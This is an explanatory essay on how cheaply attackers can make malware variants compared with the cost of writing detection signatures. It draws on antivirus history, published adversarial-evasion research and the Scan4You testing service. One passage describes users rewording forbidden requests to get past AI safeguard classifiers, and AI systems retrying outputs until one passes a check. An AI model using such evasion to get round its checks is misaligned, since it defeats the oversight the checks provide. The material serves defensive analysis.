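# The cost of making new variants against the cost of writing detection signatures

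## How signature detection works and what the cost argument claims

A detection signature is a stored pattern that identifies a file or message as known to be bad. The pattern may be a run of bytes from a computer virus, a fingerprint of a whole file, or a word on a blocked list. Antivirus programs have relied on signatures since the late 1980s, and many spam and content filters keep similar lists. A signature can be written only after someone has found the bad file or message. An attacker can exploit this by making a variant, a version that does the same thing as the original but doesn't match the stored pattern.

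The cost argument compares the effort an attacker spends on each variant with the effort a defender spends on each signature over the years. If variants become much easier to make than signatures, the defender falls behind and the signature list protects fewer and fewer people. Antivirus researchers were making this argument by the early 1990s about viruses that spread on floppy disks. It applies in much the same way to the filters that companies now place around AI models.

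### From a sample to a signature

Nachenberg (1997), an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, described the first scanners in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* as "glorified string-searching programs". The earliest file viruses attached identical copies of themselves to one program after another. An analyst studied each new virus and picked out a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to it and present in every infection. That sequence went into the antivirus program, which searched all of each executable file on the computer for every stored sequence and reported an infection if it found one.

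The analyst must choose a byte sequence that appears in every copy of the virus and rarely in anything else. The scanner will miss any copy that lacks the sequence, and will raise a false alarm, also called a false positive, if a harmless program contains it. An IBM patent, *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, gives the same two conditions.

Bontchev (1992), an antivirus researcher, wrote in *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them* that to detect a new virus, a scanner's developer must get a sample, disassemble it (turn the machine code back into readable instructions), understand it, choose a string to search for, add the string to the scanner and send the update to users. He added that the developer can often skip the detailed disassembly and choose a good string quickly. He gave this ease of maintenance as the reason scanners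 were the most widely used protection at the time.

The scale of signature detection has changed more than the routine. According to *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, analysts now run a suspect program in a sealed test environment, watch which files it changes and which network connections it opens, and then look for byte sequences that seem unique to it. The databases hold millions of signatures, and antivirus software searches them whenever a file is opened, saved or downloaded. As in the 1980s, signatures do not protect users from a new malicious program until the update that covers it arrives.

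Searching for signatures also takes time on the user's computer. Nachenberg recalled scanners that had to look for hundreds of signatures in hundreds of kilobytes of programs, on computers running at 4.77 megahertz. Antivirus companies found two shortcuts. Most viruses sat at the very start or end of a file and almost all were smaller than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find the great majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners began at the entry point, the first instruction that the computer executes when the program starts. They followed any jumps from there until they reached an instruction that did not jump, and searched for signatures only at that location. Both shortcuts relied on where virus writers usually put their code, so they could miss a virus hidden elsewhere in a file.

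### An invented example

Suppose a virus contains the characters QZ7-COPY-ALL. Real signatures are usually machine code, but matching works the same way with letters. An analyst finds these twelve characters in every copy of the virus and in no harmless program, and ships them as a signature. When a scanner scans an infected file, it finds the string and reports a match.

The virus writer now changes the 7 to an 8, which takes one keystroke. If nothing in the program depends on that character, the virus works as before, but the scanner misses it because it is still searching for QZ7-COPY-ALL.

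The analyst could add QZ8-COPY-ALL to the list, but would need another signature if the next version used QZ9. The analyst could instead shorten the signature to COPY-ALL, which matches both versions and any later one that changes only the first part. But a harmless backup program may well have a menu command called COPY-ALL, and the scanner would then report that program as infected on every computer that has it.

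Very short patterns make poor signatures because they often appear in harmless files by chance. In a file of random bytes, a given string of *n* bytes begins at any given position with probability 1/256ⁿ. A one-megabyte file therefore contains a given two-byte string about 16 times. A given four-byte string appears about once in 4,096 such files, and a ten-byte string practically never. Matches are more common in real programs, because programmers and their tools repeatedly produce the same short instruction sequences. An analyst therefore cannot rely on the calculation and has to check the string against harmless software.

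A virus writer also has many ways to change machine code without changing what it does. The Rutgers notes give an example from a common type of processor, where one instruction sets a register (a storage slot inside the processor) to zero by moving a zero into it, and another does so by combining the register with itself. The two instructions have the same result but different bytes, so a signature that contains one will miss a variant that uses the other.

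Short signatures became a problem for antivirus companies when virus writers began to encrypt their viruses. An encrypted virus scrambles its main body with a different key at each infection and carries a small routine that unscrambles it. Only that routine stays the same, so the signature had to come from it. According to Nachenberg, most of these routines had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was enough to recognise many of them. He also reported that shorter signatures led to more false alarms and more cases where the scanner correctly found an infection but named the wrong virus. Someone then had to spend time and money finding out whether the infection was real. His company added a second check. When the scanner found a doubtful match, it tried to undo the encryption and examine the main body.

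### What the different kinds of signature ignore

Most signatures ignore some of the content they check, so an attacker can evade them only by changing the rest. The common kinds range from those that ignore nothing to those that ignore a great deal.

The strictest kind of signature is the exact hash, a short number that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same number, and with a well-designed calculation, two different files almost never share one, even if they differ by only one character. A list of hashes of bad files is therefore very unlikely to cause a false alarm, but it catches only exact copies.

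| Kind of signature | What the defender stores | What it ignores | Result for the QZ8 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The hash of the whole file | Nothing | Miss |
| Byte string | QZ7-COPY-ALL | Everything outside the string | Miss |
| Byte string with a wildcard | QZ?-COPY-ALL | Everything outside the string, and the character at the question mark | Match |
| Keyword | "copy-all" | The surrounding text, and often capitals and spacing | Match |
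| Similarity rule | The original string, and a rule that 10 of 12 characters must agree | Any two changed characters, wherever they are | Match |

Wildcards were already in use in 1992, when Bontchev noted that they caught some of the viruses that had no constant string. A wildcard byte matches all 256 possible values, so one database entry replaces 256. A keyword is the equivalent for ordinary language. It has the same weakness as COPY-ALL in the example, because a filter that blocks the name of a poison also blocks the page that gives the antidote.

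A similarity rule measures how close a file is to known bad ones, so it needs a threshold. The Rutgers notes describe a looser method, used in some products, in which the scanner gives points for each suspicious trait, such as scrambled sections or an unusual combination of system functions, and flags the file when the total passes a threshold. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms on legitimate software but lets more careful attackers through. Packers, which compress a program and so change all its bytes, are a hard case because legitimate software companies use them too.

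Signatures further down the table each catch more variants, so the defender has to write fewer of them. However, the defender has to work harder to keep false alarms down.

### Where the cost argument comes from

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) proved that there cannot be a perfect virus detector, which would have made lists of signatures unnecessary. Cohen assumed that such a detector exists, then described a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus". If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so that answer is wrong too.

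Cohen concluded that any particular virus can still be detected by some check, but that every check will miss some virus. His sample virus, for example, marked each infected program with the first line 1234567. A user could protect a computer by refusing to run any program that began with that line, but an attacker who knew about the check could get past it by changing the line to 123456.

If both sides can always respond to each other, who wins depends a good deal on what each response costs, which the 1987 example does not cover. Bontchev made an early explicit claim about this in a 1992 paper. He wrote that scanning is not cost-effective in the long run, whatever the method, and credited the proof to work Cohen had published in 1990.

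Bontchev also described the conditions that made the conclusion plausible to people in his field. He counted about 1,600 existing viruses, with up to 100 new ones a month, and thought that very few antivirus producers could keep pace. He suggested that scanners were partly to blame for the number of variants, because modifying a virus until a particular scanner missed it was so easy that many would-be virus writers did it. This is in some tension with his remark that scanners are easy to maintain, but both can be true if a single signature takes little work to write and the number of new viruses overwhelms the people who write them.

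In this early form, the cost argument was a case for spending money on a different kind of protection. Bontchev, citing Cohen again, considered integrity checkers the most cost-effective defence then available. An integrity checker stores a hash or similar checksum for each program on a healthy computer and reports any program whose checksum has changed. It needs no virus samples and no updates for new viruses, but it raises a false alarm when the user installs a new version of a program, and it reports an infection only after the infection has happened.

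### The three claims

The argument as people use it today contains three separate claims, and someone can accept one of them without the others.

**Signatures work only while making new variants costs the attacker more than blocking them costs the defender.** This depends on how many variants each signature catches, as well as on the cost of each variant and each signature. In the invented example, QZ7-COPY-ALL stops one version of the virus, while QZ?-COPY-ALL stops every version that differs only in the third character. If a signature costs ten times as much as a variant but stops a hundred variants that the attacker has already made, the defender still spends less than the attacker. The attacker's costs include making sure that the altered virus still works, and the defender's include testing for false alarms and getting the update to every user.

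The cost argument claims that automation has reversed the ratio between the cost of making a variant and the cost of writing a signature. When people had to alter each virus by hand, both sides paid for skilled labour. Virus writers then built mutation engines, which write a different unscrambling program at each infection, and each additional variant came to cost almost nothing. Nachenberg judged that traditional scanning could not detect the resulting viruses "cost-effectively", though he thought that a newer technique, which runs a suspect program inside a simulated computer, had brought the cost down again. More recently, language models that rewrite code on request might make variants cheaper in the same way. Evidence for the claim has to cover both costs, because automation does not reverse the ratio if it makes signatures cheaper to the same degree as variants.

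**The same will happen to the safeguards around AI systems.** A company that offers a language model to the public often checks what users ask and what the model answers. A user, or a program working for one, can word a forbidden request a thousand ways to see which gets through. This can also happen without a human attacker, when an AI system produces many outputs at little cost, a check rejects most of them, and the system continues with whatever passed. Applying the argument about viruses to either case takes an extra step, because many of these safeguards are classifiers, models trained to score content as allowed or not, and a classifier has no list of patterns that an analyst extends one entry at a time.

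## When the defender can afford to keep up

The first claim compares the attacker's cost of making variants with the defender's cost of writing signatures. Let *F* be the one-off cost of building a generator, a program that produces variants automatically, and let *m* be the marginal cost of each variant it then produces. Let *S* be the full cost of one signature, and let *q* be its coverage, the share of the generator's future variants that it catches.

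### The break-even coverage

If each signature catches only one variant, the attacker pays *m* for each new variant and the defender pays *S* for the signature that catches it. The defender then keeps up on cost only when *m* is greater than *S*.

Most signatures catch more than that. Suppose a signature catches a share *q* of whatever the generator produces next, and the attacker has test access, which means being able to run each variant through the same scanner before using it. The attacker throws away the variants that the scanner reports and keeps the first working one that gets through, called an escape. Since a share 1 − *q* gets through, finding an escape takes 1/(1 − *q*) variants on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. An escape therefore costs *m*/(1 − *q*), and the defender keeps up when

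*m*/(1 − *q*) > *S*, which is the same as *q* > 1 − *m*/*S*.

In other words, the signature has to miss less than *m*/*S* of the variants. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* = $0.50, *S* = $200 and *F* = $20,000. A variant then costs 1/400 as much as a signature, so the break-even coverage is 99.75%.

| Coverage | Variants per escape | Attacker's cost per escape | Defender's cost per signature |
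|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $0.50 | $200 |
| 90% | 10 | $5 | $200 |
| 99% | 100 | $50 | $200 |
| 99.75% | 400 | $200 | $200 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $500 | $200 |
| 100% | No escape possible | $20,000 for a new generator | $200 |

Even when a signature catches 99% of variants, the attacker here pays only a quarter of what the defender pays. If variants become ten times cheaper, the break-even coverage rises from 99.75% to 99.975%. If signatures also become ten times cheaper, it returns to 99.75%.

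At full coverage the defender spends far less than the attacker, because each $200 signature forces the attacker to replace a $20,000 generator. At low coverage the attacker soon recovers the cost of the generator. If each signature catches only one variant, the two sides have spent the same amount after about 100 escapes, and each further escape costs the defender $199.50 more than it costs the attacker.

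The inequality treats each signature separately, but scanners keep their old signatures when they add new ones. Suppose the attacker never changes the generator, each signature catches half of the generator's variants, and each signature's misses are independent of the others'. After nine signatures, only one variant in 512 gets through, so the attacker spends an average of $256 for each one that does. The defender has then passed the break-even point after spending $1,800. The independence assumption is optimistic, since signatures for the same generator probably miss many of the same variants. Still, the accumulation of signatures gives attackers a reason to keep modifying their generators, which means paying part of *F* again.

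### Attackers who learn from their tests

The figure 1/(1 − *q*) applies to an attacker who learns nothing from variants that fail. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a more careful attacker, who starts with one message that a filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any others as tests. Because a spammer wants a passing message that stays close to the original sales pitch, Lowd and Meek assigned a cost to each change and asked how many tests it takes to find a passing message at or near the lowest cost.

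Many signatures block a message only when several features are all present. An attacker can find these features simply by changing a blocked message one feature at a time. If a change lets the message through, that feature is part of the signature. With *n* features to check, the attacker knows the whole signature after *n* tests.

Many spam filters instead add up a score, with a weight for each word, as some antivirus products do. Finding out whether a particular word ever affects the result can be extremely hard, but Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker doesn't need to know. Their method starts with a message that passes the filter and moves it step by step towards the spam. Each step undoes one change from the spam or replaces two changes with one, as long as the result still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. The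 number of tests grows as a fixed power of the number of words, far more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of tests ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. In the median run, the spammer had to add or disguise between 10 and 34 words. The search could not start in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, because it found no word that changed the result.

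At an assumed tenth of a cent per test message, those median searches would cost between $9 and $261. The spammer pays this once and can use what the search found until the filter changes, so the expense is closer to a small *F* than to *m*. Lowd and Meek left open how much of that knowledge remains useful after a company retrains its filter.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to a wider family of filters, including those that report anything outside a boundary around normal activity. Their attacker narrows the gap between blocked and passing examples without reconstructing the filter. Suppose the attacker is changing an example in a single direction and knows the smallest change that gets it past the filter only to within a factor of 1,000. By their formula, seven tests are enough to find that change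 to within 10%. They too assumed that the filter stays the same during the search.

Much of the attacker's advantage comes from test access. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) described another experiment by Lowd and Meek, in which spammers added random or common words without testing the messages first. This failed against a naive Bayes filter, a common type that weighs words. An attacker without test access also has to pay to deliver the variants that fail. If delivery costs *d*, each success costs (*m* + *d*)/(1 − *q*) instead of *m*/(1 − *q*) + *d*. With 99% coverage and an assumed $5 for delivery, that is $550 instead of $55.

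Antivirus companies can hardly stop malware authors from testing variants against their products, because they sell the same product to everyone. In *The Malware Author Testing Challenge*, Moni, Salahudeen and Somayaji asked whether a company could make these tests less reliable by giving each customer a random part of its signature list. A variant that evades the attacker's copy might then be caught by the victim's. With their sample payoffs, the company did best by shipping about 88% of its signatures to each customer.

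The benefit is small, though. By Moni and colleagues' formula, the company's score improves from −0.95 when it ships everything to about −0.89. That improvement depends on their assumption that catching a malicious program on a customer's computer is worth twenty times as much as having the attacker discard it after a test. They called the results preliminary.

### Signatures learned from samples

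Defenders can automate too. In the 2000s researchers built programs that compared captured attacks with normal network traffic and wrote signatures from the differences. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) considered the first of these programs highly successful against attackers who did not adapt, but warned that wide use would give attackers a reason to adapt.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, calculated how many mistakes an adapting attacker can force on any program that learns signatures. In their model, the correct signature consists of *n* byte strings that appear together in every copy of the attack. Such shared features are called invariants, and variants usually share them because they would not work without them. The attacker adds decoys, so that for each real string the program has *r* candidates it cannot tell apart.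 The program guesses, finds out whether it was right, and tries again.

With *n* strings and *r* candidates for each, there are *rⁿ* possible signatures. The attacker can force at least *n* log *r* mistakes on any program that doesn't make random choices, and on average at least half as many on one that does. The attacker can force many more if the program may make only one kind of mistake. This means *n*(*r* − 1) misses if the program must never raise a false alarm, or *rⁿ* − 1 false alarms if it must never miss an attack.

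With 10 strings, 100 candidates for each, and logarithms to base 2, the general minimum is 66 mistakes. The minimum rises to 990 misses for a program that may never raise a false alarm, and to about 10²⁰ false alarms for one that may never miss. If each mistake cost the defender another $200 signature, 66 mistakes would cost $13,200, less than the $20,000 generator, while 990 would cost $198,000. Which side pays more can therefore depend on how strictly the defender has to avoid false alarms.

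The mistakes eventually end because the attacker in this model cannot change the real strings. Venkataraman and colleagues also found a lower minimum number of mistakes for attacks that look unlike normal traffic. If at most half of the real strings ever appear together in a harmless message, the minimum in the example falls from 66 to about seven, at least for programs that add up weights. A program that writes signatures automatically has a better chance when the attack needs something that ordinary traffic rarely contains.

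### Response time

A defender who can pay for every signature may still deliver them too late. Suppose a new escape appears every 30 minutes and the response time, from first sighting a variant to protecting users against it, is four hours. Users are then unprotected against eight escapes at any moment. Free signatures would not change this number if each one still took four hours to arrive. To reduce it, the defender has to shorten the response time or make escapes less frequent.

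In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues measured the effect of such a delay by simulating a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. They modelled it on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. In their best case, where every machine on the internet received the defender's information at the same moment, one signature matching the worm's content held infections to 1% of vulnerable machines if it arrived within two hours. Without any defence, the worm had reached 55% of them on average after four hours, so a signature that took four hours to arrive would have come too late for more than half.

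Moore and colleagues also tested blacklists, which block the addresses of infected machines. Each entry stops a single source, so a blacklist resembles a list of signatures that each catch one variant. The blacklist needed a response time of 20 minutes or less to work as well as a content signature with a response time of two hours. They pointed out that a worm that kept changing its content could, at the extreme, require a separate signature for every infected machine, in which case content signatures would do no better than a blacklist.

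Faster worms left defenders much less time. To hold infections to 10% of vulnerable machines, a content signature had to arrive within 18 minutes if the worm made 100 connection attempts per second, ten times Code-Red's rate. Even with an instant response, that worm infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines when filters were placed only at the 100 largest internet providers, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks.

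Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019) reached a more hopeful result in *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*. A worm that spreads faster also gives the defender samples faster, so in their model the share of attacks that the filter misses falls as samples accumulate. After *l* samples, that share is (*A*/(*A* + *l*))^α, where a large *A* delays learning and a large α speeds it up. If *A* is 1,000 and α is 2, the filter misses a quarter of attacks after 1,000 samples and one in a hundred after 9,000.

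They proved that the worm stops spreading only if α is greater than 1. In that case the number of infected machines stays below a fixed limit, however fast the worm scans for new victims. For a worm like Code-Red, with 350,000 vulnerable machines and a defender who captures one attack in a thousand, the limit was 83 machines when α was 2 and 42 when α was 3.

The two models disagree about speed mainly because Valizadeh and van Dijk assume that the defender updates the signature after every sample and delivers it everywhere without delay. With a delay of even a few minutes, a faster worm infects more machines before the first signature arrives, as in the simulations by Moore and colleagues. Valizadeh and van Dijk also leave out attackers who feed the defender misleading samples. The most useful part of their model for the cost argument is the condition on α, because a defender who learns too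 slowly from each sample never catches up, however many samples come in.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

An attacker who works for money can spend more than the defender and still profit, provided the attack brings in more than it costs. Most of the income from a variant that evades detection comes before the signature arrives, so the attacker continues as long as the income in that period exceeds the cost of making and delivering the variant.

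Suppose, again with assumed figures, that an escape earns $40 an hour and costs $30 to deliver. With a response time of four hours, it earns $160, so the attacker profits if finding it costs less than $130. At $0.50 per variant, that holds up to about 99.6% coverage. At 99.7%, finding an escape costs $167, so the attacker loses money, even though the defender still pays more, at $200 per signature. If the response time falls to two hours, 99% coverage is enough to remove the attacker's profit.

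The defender may also be able to afford to spend more than the attacker, because all the users of a product share the cost of a signature. Answering an escape every 30 minutes with a $200 signature costs about $3.5 million a year, while an attacker facing no coverage pays less than $9,000 for the same number of variants. A company with 10 million users can cover its cost with 35 cents a year from each of them. A hundred such attackers would raise that to $35 a year per user, which is a serious sum for a consumer product.

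In a targeted attack, the defender can fail even when a variant costs more than a signature. A spy who wants one company's files may need only one variant. Suppose that variant takes $50,000 of skilled work to make, and a signature for it costs $200. Then *m* is 250 times *S*, but the files may be gone before anyone finds the variant. The examples of profit and shared costs show the opposite case, in which defenders can sometimes keep up without a cost advantage.

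Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, worked out when reacting to attacks is good enough. Their defender has a fixed budget, learns of a weakness only when an attacker uses it, and then gradually moves money towards the weaknesses under attack. They measured success by the attacker's return, which is the payoff divided by the cost. Over enough rounds, this defender held the return almost as low as the best fixed defence planned with complete knowledge of the system would have.

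The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move money freely. Theft of card numbers can meet the first condition, since a company usually survives several such thefts, but the spy's single theft may not. Barth and colleagues also deliberately left out the contest over individual fixes and assumed that each extra dollar of defence makes attacks a little more expensive. Their theorem therefore supports reacting to attacks in general more than it supports using signature lists.

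In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four commercial detectors on 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious, and simulated the total cost to a buyer, including labour and damage from attacks. Each product caught between 34% and 55% of the malicious files. Of the two products that ran on users' own computers, the one based on signatures was cheaper overall than the one based on machine learning. The machine learning product became the cheaper of the two when they assumed that malicious files that were harder to detect, such as ones never seen before, did more damage than the rest.

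## What a new variant costs the attacker

The examples so far assumed that a variant costs $0.50. The real cost fell a long way before language models arrived. In the late 1980s a programmer had to spend time on each variant, but by 1992 some viruses could produce their own variants without further work from their authors. Criminals later began selling each other the remaining steps, such as disguising a file and checking it against antivirus products, and some of their prices are now public.

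### Changing a virus by hand

A programmer who alters a virus by hand has to find bytes that can change without breaking anything, change them and test the result. Nachenberg explained that changing bytes at random would most likely make the virus crash the infected program, which would alert the user. There is no generator to build, so the fixed cost *F* is zero, and each variant has the full marginal cost *m* in labour.

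The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reports that a Bulgarian virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger claimed to have written a whole virus, Anthrax, in less than a week. Altering an existing virus was much less work, and Bontchev thought it was easy enough to attract many would-be virus writers.

Existing viruses were also cheap. *From Michelangelo to Self-Mutating Engine* (Botezatu, 2008) describes an American who sold a collection of a few thousand virus files for up to $100, or a few cents per file. The buyer still had to alter any virus that scanners already detected, so most of the cost of a useful variant was the programmer's time.

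### Encrypting the body

Encryption automated part of the work of making new variants. Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, named Cascade as one of the first encrypted viruses for DOS, the operating system on most early PCs.

Suppose the virus with the text QZ7-COPY-ALL moves every letter and digit forward by a secret number of places, called the key. A key of 1 turns the text into RA8-DPQZ-BMM, and a key of 2 turns it into SB9-EQRA-CNN. A scanner that searches for the original text won't find it in either copy. But every copy also carries a readable decryption routine that moves the characters back, and only the key in that routine differs between copies.

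The attacker writes the encryption once, and a computer can then produce each newly scrambled body in a moment. But to escape a signature taken from the decryption routine, the attacker has to rewrite that routine by hand, which takes skilled labour.

Some viruses could choose among several routines. Win95/Memorial, a Windows virus that Ször and Ferrie examined, could build 96. A defender could in principle write a signature for each, but Ször and Ferrie considered this impractical. Some products they tested missed some copies of the virus.

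### Mutation engines

A polymorphic virus chooses a new key and also writes a new decryption routine at each infection. One of the earliest, Flip, appeared in July 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992). The virus's mutation engine writes these routines. It can express the same calculation with different instructions and add instructions that have no effect, so the routines may have no useful run of bytes in common. Nachenberg estimates that some of the more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines.

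Once decrypted, the main body of the virus is the same in every copy. It includes the engine, because each copy needs the engine to produce the next one.

Most of the attacker's work now went into building the engine. Nachenberg wrote that virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate one. Most engines were far more complex than the viruses that carried them, because each routine had to look random and still decrypt the body correctly. Once an engine worked, its author had nothing more to do and the infected computers supplied the processing time, so *m* was practically zero.

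Suppose an engine takes eight 40-hour weeks to write, while altering and testing a virus by hand takes one hour. The engine saves its author time once it has produced more than 320 variants. After 100,000 variants, the author has spent an average of less than 12 seconds of work on each.

That calculation assumes the engine works. Ször and Ferrie remarked that after weeks or months of effort, a new polymorphic virus often never spread because of its bugs. The fixed cost of a successful engine therefore includes the effort spent on some failed ones.

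Dark Avenger spread this one-time effort over many viruses. In early 1992 he released his Mutation Engine (MtE) for other people to attach to their own viruses. The Christian Science Monitor reported that he uploaded it to several computer bulletin boards with instructions and a Bulgarian phone number for technical support, which nobody answered.

*Mutation Engine Report* (Yetiser, 1992) describes the engine as a module of just over 2 kilobytes that came with fairly detailed documentation and a small demonstration virus. A virus writer linked the module into a virus, which then called it at each infection to produce an encrypted copy of the virus's code and a matching decryption routine. Yetiser noted that linking the engine to an existing virus was not trivial. But many virus writers probably could not have written a polymorphic virus from scratch, and the engine greatly reduced their work.

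Yetiser's tests also give some idea of how little effort each variant took. A simple program created small harmless files, and two MtE viruses infected them, producing 4,400 variants over three tests on ordinary PCs. The engine appeared to generate correct code every time. It left the virus unencrypted in about 5.5% of cases, but those copies still worked and produced encrypted ones.

Antivirus researchers had expected many viruses built with MtE, but Botezatu wrote that only a few appeared, because virus writers soon realised that a scanner able to recognise the engine would catch everything built with it. Other programmers released their own engines, including the Trident Polymorphic Engine and the Nuke Encryption Device. Sharing an engine saved each user most of the initial work, but they could all lose their protection at once.

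Other virus writers tried to vary the body. BadBoy, a DOS virus that Ször and Ferrie described, had eight subroutines and could put them in any order, which gives 40,320 versions. Win32/Ghost had ten subroutines and could produce 3,628,800 versions. Yet Ször and Ferrie said that search strings could detect both viruses. Producing millions of variants with almost no effort does little for an attacker if they all still contain the strings that a scanner looks for.

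### Generators that stay on the attacker's server

A polymorphic virus has to carry its mutation engine to reproduce, so anyone who captures the virus also gets the engine. An analyst can take the engine apart, or run it to make thousands of samples, as Yetiser did.

Attackers can hide the generator from defenders by keeping it on a server and distributing only the files it produces, a method called server-side polymorphism. Defenders then have to guess from the files how the generator works. The server can offer a changed file at regular intervals or at every download. The attackers can also rewrite the generator or the malicious program at any time, which the author of a self-reproducing virus cannot do once it has spread.

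For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four pay-per-install services between August 2010 and February 2011. These services infect computers and charge clients for installing malicious programs on them. One service, Zlob, let its partners request a fresh copy of the program that starts an infection. The researchers requested it 27 times in a row and received 27 working files of the same size, each with a different hash.

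The Storm worm of 2007 was the best-known early example of server-side polymorphism. It first arrived in emails with the subject line "230 dead as storm batters Europe". It was not strictly a worm, because it infected a computer only when a user opened an attachment or installed a program from a link. In August 2007, Storm emails gave false login details for music, dating and other clubs, and the linked websites prompted visitors to install an "applet" to log in securely.

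The Storm Worm file changed about every 30 minutes, according to The Register's *Storm Worm of a thousand faces*. When a security researcher downloaded one version, only 14 of 32 antivirus programs detected it. By the time many of the others added signatures later that day, the server would have replaced the file several times.

Computerwoche's *RSA* reported that one security vendor had counted more than 40,000 distinct variants of Storm. The vendor's spokesman said the attackers sent out each variant in a short burst, which often ended before a signature was ready. A single file that changes every 30 minutes has only 48 versions a day, so it would take more than two years to reach 40,000. But Storm spread from many machines, and some analysts saw hundreds of different files in a day.

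The number of files also exaggerates how often the attackers made a serious change. In *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*, Mathur and Kapoor (2007) studied Tibs, the program Storm's authors used to encrypt and disguise their files. They compared successive files from the servers and found that some parts changed much more often than others.

| What changed | How often | What stayed the same |
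|---|---|---|
| The encryption key, and so most of the file's bytes | A couple of times an hour | The code of the decryption routine, apart from the key |
| The code of the decryption routine | Every couple of days | The method of decryption |
| The method of decryption | Every week to more than a month | The practice of decrypting four bytes at a time |

If the server changes only the key for two days, it produces roughly 100 different files that share one decryption routine. A single signature for that routine could catch all of them, and Mathur and Kapoor expected such a signature to work for a day or two. Defenders who wrote such signatures therefore faced a new undetected variant every couple of days, while those who relied on hashes faced one every half hour.

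The cost of each escape is harder to estimate. A program can change a key without human work, but Mathur and Kapoor did not know how much of the work on the decryption routine was automatic. They thought the arrangement was dangerous because it let the attackers combine automatic changes with occasional human work. If an engineer spent a few hours on each new routine, Storm's cost per escape was far higher than the number of files suggests.

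Even so, the antivirus companies struggled. Mathur and Kapoor downloaded 60 samples over about a month and immediately ran each one through 26 scanners. No product accurately identified every sample with a signature. Looser rules that flag suspicious files did better, and detection improved on days when the attackers had made no significant change.

### Buying repacking and private tests

By 2010, an attacker didn't need to write a generator. Caballero and colleagues reported that pay-per-install services and their clients used packers sold by third parties to change the bytes of their programs. The U.S. Justice Department calls it "crypting" when criminals use such software to make malicious programs hard to detect, according to The Hacker News (2025).

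Most attackers repacked their programs much less often than the technology allowed. In August 2010, the average malware family in the study by Caballero and colleagues got a new file every 11 days. For the ten families that the researchers downloaded most often, the average was 6.5 days. The fastest, a fake antivirus program called Securitysuite, changed more than twice a day and went through 100 files that month. The slower groups may have found that each file lasted long enough to make money, or repacking may still have taken some effort.

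Attackers also paid to test their files against antivirus scanners. Public scanning websites were risky because they often pass uploaded files to antivirus companies, which can then write signatures. Caballero and colleagues found that pay-per-install services told their clients and partners not to use such sites. Private services offered the same kind of test and promised to keep the files secret.

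Scan4You, which opened in 2009, was one of the largest counter-antivirus services. It charged $0.15 for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*. A customer who used the whole monthly allowance paid $0.0003 per scan.

These prices greatly reduce the cost of searching for an escape. In the earlier example, finding an escape at 99.9% coverage took 1,000 variants and cost $500. If a generator makes variants for free and the attacker uses the full allowance, the same search costs 30 cents. A defender who pays $200 per signature would then spend less than the attacker only if each signature missed fewer than about one variant in 670,000. Cheap tests don't help the attacker, though, if every variant contains the feature the signature detects.

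Scan4You's customers could also automate the search through a connection that let other programs submit files directly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The developer of Citadel, a kit for building malware, added this connection to the kit. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Another customer used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from American shops and cost one retailer about $292 million.

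The testing service's operators earned far less. Trend Micro estimated the service's income at up to $15,000 a month in 2013, and thought it might later have doubled or tripled. One operator was sentenced to 14 years in prison. Few people may want to risk prison for that income, so arrests could make testing services scarcer.

After Scan4You went offline in 2017, Trend Micro saw no considerable growth in the traffic of Scan4You's largest remaining competitor, and concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had stopped using such services. But Trend Micro's data covered only the web addresses that customers checked, so it would have missed customers who tested only files.

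The trade was still going in 2025. On 27 May, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) described as a large-scale testing service, and its related crypting websites. A customer could use the crypting sites to disguise a program and AVCheck to test whether the disguise worked. The seizures were part of Operation Endgame, a campaign against cybercriminals then about two years old, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*.

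### What stayed expensive

A variant is useful only if it still works, and attackers sometimes delivered files that did not. Caballero and colleagues found that 8% of the files they downloaded in August 2010 produced no network traffic when run. They examined 243 of these by hand and concluded that the files were corrupt. They did not trace the damage to repacking, but clients who distributed such files gained nothing from doing so. An attacker who wants to avoid delivering broken files has to run each new variant as well as scan it, and the Scan4You prices covered only scanning.

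Delivering malware cost much more than testing it. In the same study, pay-per-install services charged $100 to $180 for every thousand computers in the most expensive regions, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mainly in Asia. Installing a program on 10,000 American computers therefore cost $1,000 to $1,800. Testing a separate variant for each of those computers would have used a tenth of the monthly allowance that Scan4You sold for $30, or $3 worth.

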